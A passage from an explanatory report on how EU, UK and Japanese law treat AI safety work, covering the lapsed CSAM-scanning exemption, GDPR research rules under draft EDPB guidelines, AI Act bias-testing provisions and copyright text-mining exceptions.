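| 16 March 2026 | Talks between Parliament and the member states failed |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228 |
| 3 April 2026 | The exemption expired |
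| Late July 2026 | The member states gave final approval to a new exemption, lasting until 3 April 2028 |

The dispute was mainly about what companies could look for. Birgit Sippel, Parliament's lead negotiator, argued in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* for limiting scans to images that had already been identified and hashed, and to material reported by flaggers. She also wanted to protect end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages. More than 800 scientists and researchers had signed an open letter questioning whether the proposed detection technology was reliable. Matching a known image is much more reliable than using a classifier on a new one, and a small error rate can produce many false accusations when a company scans billions of private messages.

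The member states wanted the Commission's proposal without changes, according to Agence Europe (2026). Both sides therefore supported some extension, but they could not agree on its terms, so there was none for nearly sixteen weeks. During that time, a company that wanted to scan messages had to either stop or continue without a specific legal basis. In March, Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations.

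The final regulation kept the Commission's end date and included amendments from Parliament, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). Negotiations on the permanent law continue, so the same problem could return in April 2028.

### A ban on generating the images

In May 2026, EU governments also agreed on a text that would change the AI Act to ban companies from selling, putting into service or using AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the ban on systems that generate CSAM would have "limited lawful exceptions".

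How useful these exceptions are to safety teams depends on whether they cover testing. Without a testing exception, a ban on "using" such a system could apply to someone who prompts a model to test its safeguards. A testing exception would probably not be enough on its own, because making or possessing the images would still be illegal under national criminal law. The UK's scheme avoids this problem by listing the criminal offences it protects testers from.

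### Who gets permission, and for how long

A consent-only rule for AI training could include a safety exemption modelled on these laws, with named organisations, a defined purpose and conditions that a regulator could enforce. For CSAM, there is good reason to keep the list of organisations short, since each additional holder could leak the images. The case for a short list is weaker for hateful messages or threats, which researchers can usually possess lawfully.

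A short list of authorised testers can also exclude the people most likely to find a problem. The Stanford study began when someone outside the university reported suspicious content in the training set after failing to get anyone to act. The researchers did not work for LAION or for the company behind Stable Diffusion. A law that authorised only developers and a few charities might leave such a team unprotected, unless the team could work through a body with permission, as Stanford did with Microsoft's scanning service.

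An end date forces legislators to reconsider an exemption that intrudes on people's privacy. But if they can't agree on a replacement, the original prohibition returns automatically, even when most of them want some exemption to continue. Under a law like the US Senate bill, a company that went on scanning messages without consent after a safety exemption lapsed could owe the minimum damages to every person whose messages it scanned.

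Legislators could reduce this risk by letting existing permissions continue for a fixed period, perhaps a year, while they negotiate a replacement. They could also set a deadline for the regulations that bring an exemption into effect.

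## Research exemptions and safety work

UK law will explicitly permit the work of authorised testers. A team that trains a classifier on threats, or studies how people misuse chatbots, has to rely on more general law. The GDPR has no exemption for AI safety, but it has lighter rules for scientific research, which a safety team can use only if its work qualifies. The US Senate bill has no research exemption, and India's act has one but does not define research.

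The most detailed guide to the European rules is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the board adopted as a draft on 15 April.

### What research status changes

| | Ordinary processing | Scientific research |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing data collected for another purpose | The organisation must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one | The GDPR presumes that it is |
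| Storage | Only as long as the original purpose requires | Longer, for foreseeable projects in a specified area |
| Consent | For a specific purpose | For a whole area of research, with extra safeguards ("broad consent") |
| Requests for erasure | The organisation must comply if the person has a valid ground, with some exceptions | It may also refuse if deletion would seriously impair the research |
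| Objections | It must stop unless it has compelling grounds | It may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest |

The GDPR's research exemptions require safeguards under Article 89. Researchers must anonymise the data if the project can work without identities, and otherwise replace names with codes. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, they may also need ethical review, a secure computing environment or contracts that forbid anyone to re-identify people.

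The presumption about reuse matters most to companies, because they already hold abuse reports and conversation logs. A platform could reuse harassment reports for research, or pass them to a university, without either having to do a compatibility check. Both the platform and the university would still need a legal basis. Legitimate interest can often carry over from the original use, but consent usually cannot, because people agreed to a different use.

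Broad consent has to name a field, such as oncology or criminology, since "scientific research" alone is too vague. The EDPB also rules out making research consent a condition of a service that does not need the research, which adds to the doubts about WildChat's consent screen. In the EDPB's example, a chain of fitness studios asks new members whether it may share their pseudonymised data for sports medicine. People who refuse can still join, a committee approves each project, and the consent expires after three years. A chatbot company could ask users to share conversations for safety research in much the same way.

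### Research on people who would refuse

An organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the people concerned must normally inform them. The EDPB allows exceptions in two examples that resemble safety work. In the first, researchers study reports of suspected child abuse by teachers, medical staff and police officers. Telling the alleged abusers would lead them to object and could make the study impossible, so the researchers don't have to inform them if they add safeguards such as ethical approval and secure storage. In the second, researchers interview victims of domestic violence, and a legal duty of secrecy prevents them from informing the alleged perpetrators, who might retaliate.

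A team working with messages donated by stalking victims could make a similar case. The stalker could refuse under a strict consent-only rule, but under the research exemption he might not learn of the project until later, if at all. The EDPB still expects researchers who withhold individual notices to publish general information about the project or to inform people once that would no longer damage the research.

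The research exception to the right to erasure is less useful to people who build classifiers. The EDPB reads it narrowly and considers how many people are in the data. Deleting one patient's data might ruin a study of a rare disease, but deleting one message would hardly change a classifier trained on 50,000 abusive messages. The sender would first need a ground for erasure, usually a successful objection based on his particular situation. The team could reject the objection if its work was necessary for a public-interest task, but the number of people in the data matters there too. A large collection therefore gives researchers a weaker reason to refuse any single request, and repeated requests could remove much of it.

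### The six factors

The GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes privately funded work and technological development. The EDPB accepts this but wants the work to be genuinely scientific. It lists six factors:

1. Method: the team works systematically, normally with a hypothesis or, in exploratory work, a stated objective.
2. Ethics: the team follows the ethical standards of its field.
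3. Verifiability: outsiders can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review, and the team shares its results now or later. It may protect such things as trade secrets.
4. Independence: the researchers are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish what they find. They are qualified in the field or work under someone who is.
5. Purpose: the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also has a commercial aim.
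6. Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

If a project meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is research. Otherwise the organisation has to justify the claim, and the more factors the project meets, the more likely the organisation is to succeed.

The EDPB gives the example of an invented start-up, GSPM AI, that wants to study bias in generative models. The start-up applies to a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results, but lets the researchers choose their method. It forms a joint group with a university faculty, the university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB treats this as research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

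The start-up meets most of the factors with outside help. The foundation imposes the scientific conditions, and the university supplies qualified researchers and an ethics board. The example doesn't show whether the start-up could have qualified without that help.

In the opposite example, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. Marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees the results, and only the company benefits. The EDPB's June 2026 summary, *Scientific research*, advises organisations to ask whether their project is "purely an internal data analytics exercise".

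### Three safety projects

The table applies the factors to a university that builds a public classifier for hate speech, a company that keeps its red-teaming data to itself, and an independent evaluator that tests a company's model under contract. The EDPB has not ruled on any of these cases.

| Factor | University classifier | Company's unpublished red-teaming | Contracted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
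| Method | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Ethics | Yes, with approval from an ethics board | Only if the company arranges a review | Only if someone arranges a review |
| Verifiability | Yes | No | If the contract allows publication |
| Independence | Yes | Doubtful | If the evaluator chooses its questions and methods |
| Purpose | Yes | Mixed | Probably |
| Contribution | Yes | Possible, but outsiders cannot build on it | Yes, if others can read the results |

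The university should qualify easily, including for preparatory work such as filtering and labelling posts. It must share its results, but that does not entitle it to publish the posts. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifying data appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with consent. The university could instead follow the EDPB's example of a schools database, in which approved researchers work remotely on pseudonymised records and can download only aggregated results. Other teams could then check the classifier but would find it harder to train their own on the same posts.

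Much of the company's red-teaming data doesn't need a research exemption, because its own staff and contractors write the prompts and their contracts can cover the use. The question of an exemption arises when the team adds real users' conversations or tests what the model reveals about real people. If the company publishes nothing, it fails the verifiability criterion. It probably also fails the independence criterion if the managers responsible for selling the model decide what the team may test and report.

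Failing the test does not make the work illegal. The company may still have a legitimate interest in keeping its model safe, but it has to do the compatibility check itself and cannot use the longer storage period or the research exceptions for sensitive data. It could also try to meet the test by publishing its methods and failure rates while withholding prompts that still work, since the EDPB asks teams to share results "with other parties" but accepts limits on access. The EDPB doesn't mention dangerous details as a reason for secrecy, but they seem at least as good a reason as trade secrets. Giving the team real freedom to publish would probably be harder, since some of its findings would embarrass the company.

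An evaluator's legal role depends first on who decides what to study. If the company writes the test plan and the evaluator carries it out, the evaluator is a "processor". The EDPB gives the example of a contract research organisation that monitors a vaccine trial and analyses the results for the trial's sponsor. A processor may use the data only as instructed, so whether the work is research depends on the company's purpose. If the evaluator designs the study and chooses the data it needs, it is a "controller", with its own duties and claim to research status. If the two write the plan together, they are normally joint controllers. Paying for a study does not by itself make the company a controller.

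A contract that lets the company veto publication would count against the evaluator on both verifiability and independence. An evaluator working as a processor would also break the GDPR if it used conversations for its own study without permission.

### Hateful posts need their own exception

Research status does not lift the ban on processing special category data, and the EDPB's allowance for incidental collection does not cover posts that a team deliberately collects to build a classifier. A post abusing a woman for being Muslim reveals her religion and perhaps the writer's politics, so the team needs an exception for both people's data.

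One exception covers information that people have plainly made public about themselves. The EDPB interprets this exception strictly, and researchers should check that a platform's users had to actively choose to post publicly. In its example, psychologists who study social media use make this check before collecting health information from young adults' public profiles. They also replace names with codes, notify the users through the platform and let them object. The exception does not cover what friends or strangers post about someone. It could therefore apply to the politics of the man who wrote the abuse, but not to the religion of the woman he abused.

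The target of an abusive post could give explicit consent, possibly broad consent to research on online abuse. The poster is unlikely to consent, but the team might not need his consent if his own politics were plainly public. A collection of public posts donated by their targets could be lawful on this combination of grounds. This approach would not work for private messages, and the collection would contain only the abuse that targets were willing to hand over.

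Only national or EU research law could cover both people without the consent of either. The EDPB lists laws in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden that are meant to provide a research exception, though it has not reviewed them. Germany's federal data protection act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the data is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the person concerned. The EDPB also refers to EU rules that give vetted researchers access to data from the largest platforms, an obvious source of hateful posts.

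Threats raise a further problem because many are crimes. The GDPR allows organisations to process data about offences, including alleged ones, only under official control or where the law authorises it. A private team that collects death threats may therefore need a second legal authorisation even if no message reveals anyone's religion or health.

National laws also differ. Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), four academics from Malta, Denmark and Germany, warned in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* that a research consortium may be able to rely on an exception in one country but need a licence or special approval in another. They added that researchers often cannot find and remove sensitive details about third parties in posts without first collecting and reading them, and that both steps already count as processing. They asked the EDPB to approve a screening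 procedure in which researchers would hold new material in a separate environment, check it before analysing it, and immediately delete or quarantine whatever they had no right to use.

### Objections to the draft

Industry and academics both complained about the six factors, for different reasons. The industry case comes from the *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (CIPL, 2026). CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include more than 80 member companies. It pointed out that EU legislation defines research broadly and does not require peer review, publication or independence. It argued that the factors are modelled on universities and clinics, whereas companies share knowledge through patents, industry benchmarks and conference talks. It asked the EDPB to confirm that exploratory AI research and model evaluation can qualify, and to add an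 example in which company researchers meet the factors themselves.

The request for an example is reasonable, given how much GSPM AI depends on its partners, but the other half of the complaint is weaker. The draft could probably already accommodate patents, benchmarks and talks, since they all show results to outsiders, though none of them would help a team whose work never leaves the company.

CIPL also called the checks on public posts unworkable for large AI datasets, because nobody can verify each user's intention. It proposed checking a platform as a whole instead. That would suit a team building a classifier, though the EDPB's own example already relies mostly on the platform's settings and privacy policy.

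Sant and colleagues argued that scientists should decide what counts as science. They worried that regulators could use the EDPB's factors to judge a study's merit, which might interfere with academic freedom. Exploratory or citizen-led projects may fail the usual tests, and nobody can foresee every benefit of basic research. They wanted the EDPB to use the factors only to determine whether an organisation is really using the data for research.

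Some outside test seems unavoidable, however. Otherwise, a company could call the training of a commercial chatbot research and claim every advantage in the right-hand column of the first table. Publication is a fairly good test because it is easy to check and puts little burden on honest researchers. It works worst for safety teams, who sometimes have good reasons not to publish their findings.

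The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. It can be slow to do so. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest took just over two years to go from the consultation draft to the final version of 10 November.

### A definition in the GDPR itself

Legislators may settle the question first. The Digital Omnibus, which would also confirm legitimate interest as a basis for AI, would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Under the Commission's proposal, research must add to knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to benefit society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and meet ethical standards. It may also serve a commercial interest. The definition covers roughly half of the EDPB's factors and leaves out publication and independence. A company's red team would have a better chance of qualifying, but would still have to explain how secret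 work adds to society's knowledge.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the definition of scientific research should include AI work, according to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be research. Others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. An exclusion aimed at chatbot companies would also cover the university's hate-speech classifier, because it is an AI system that has to be trained. Testing a finished model might fall outside the exclusion, depending on the wording.

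The two lead negotiators also disagree on how to define research. Aura Salla's definition follows the OECD's standard one for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Kaljurand's definition would probably exclude most company safety teams, and an evaluator paid by a company might not qualify as "autonomous".

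In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the member states' version but asked for amendments. The association wants the definition to depend on methods, openness and independence instead of expected usefulness.

### Sensitive data for bias testing

The AI Act has an exception that requires neither publication nor independence, but it covers only bias. Legislators revised the exception in a separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They adopted the package on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It took effect on 27 July.

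The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, process special category data to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions. The data must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must not be sufficient. The provider must limit reuse, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The package also extended this option to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

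In January the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to keep the strict necessity test when widening the exception, National Law Review reported. The final deal reinstated the test, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A company could use the exception to check whether its hate-speech classifier wrongly flags more posts by Muslim or gay users than by others, but not to gather hateful posts to train the classifier to recognise hate in general. A classifier that misses abuse of Roma people more often than abuse of other groups is a middle case. Correcting this bias may require real examples, but the company would have to show that synthetic ones were not good enough. The duty to delete the data also means that nobody can use the exception to build a permanent test set like Sony's FHIBE, which relies on consent.

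### Who can ignore a copyright opt-out

Copyright is a separate obstacle, since a team may be allowed to process the personal data in a post and still have no right to copy the text. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out of Article 3, and contract terms that forbid such mining are unenforceable.

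The directive defines a research organisation as a body, such as a university or institute, that works on a non-profit basis, reinvests all its profits in research or has a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A company with decisive influence over the body must not get preferential access to its results. A non-profit evaluator could qualify, but a company's internal team could not, even if its work is scientific. If a forum blocks AI crawlers, a university may still copy its extremist posts to train a classifier, but a company may not.

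The best-known test of Article 3 concerns LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B image list. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued after finding one of his pictures in the list. LAION had downloaded the picture from a stock agency's website to check with software whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade the use of automated programs.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under Germany's implementation of Article 3. It accepted that building a dataset can count as scientific research if the organisation publishes it free of charge, even if companies also train on it. It found no proof that a company controlled LAION or had preferential access. The court suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be a valid opt-out under Article 4, but did not need to decide the question.

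Kneschke appealed, and Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal in December 2025. It held that LAION could rely on both exceptions, because the agency's wording had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Publication helped LAION much as it helps a research team under the EDPB's factors. A company that had built the same list for its own use could have relied only on Article 4, where it would have faced the argument about the opt-out. But free publication also spread LAION-5B's links to abuse images.

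Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, notes that EU copyright law relies on the concept of research without defining it. The Commission is consulting on a single copyright exception for research, which would need a definition of research. The definition that legislators write into the GDPR could therefore also determine who may ignore an opt-out.

### Britain and Japan

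The UK's version of the GDPR defines scientific research more broadly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, research is scientific if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. The act does not require publication or independence. A company's internal safety team would have a good chance of qualifying, at least if it worked systematically and kept proper records. To use special category data for research, it would also have to show that the work was in the public interest.

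The British copyright exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. A university can copy articles it has lawful access to for such research, but a company developing a product cannot. A British company may therefore find it easier to justify using the personal details in a forum post under data protection law than copying the post itself under copyright law.

Article 30-4 of Japan's copyright act allows anyone, including a company, to use a work for data analysis or other purposes that do not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Training a classifier to label threats fits this exception well, since the purpose is not to enjoy the threats and the classifier does not compete with their authors. The article does not provide an exemption from privacy law.

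The last table shows how each of these laws applies to a company's own safety team. The copyright rows cover only the right to copy a work, and a team that complies with them still has obligations to the people the work describes.

| Law | Who qualifies | For what | A company's internal safety team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR research rules, on the EDPB's draft reading | Any organisation whose work is genuinely scientific | Easier reuse, longer storage and broad consent, with a separate exception for sensitive data | Probably not if it publishes nothing |
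| AI Act, Article 4a | Providers and deployers of AI systems and models | Using sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Yes, but only for bias |
| EU copyright directive, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Mining for scientific research, even if the rights holder objects | No |
| EU copyright directive, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Mining for any purpose, unless the rights holder has opted out | Yes, if it respects opt-outs |
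| UK data protection law since the 2025 act | Anyone whose research can reasonably be described as scientific | Similar advantages to the GDPR's | Probably, with a public-interest test for sensitive data |
| UK copyright law | Anyone with lawful access | Analysis for non-commercial research | Probably not |
| Japanese copyright act, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Data analysis and other uses that do not involve enjoying the work | Yes |
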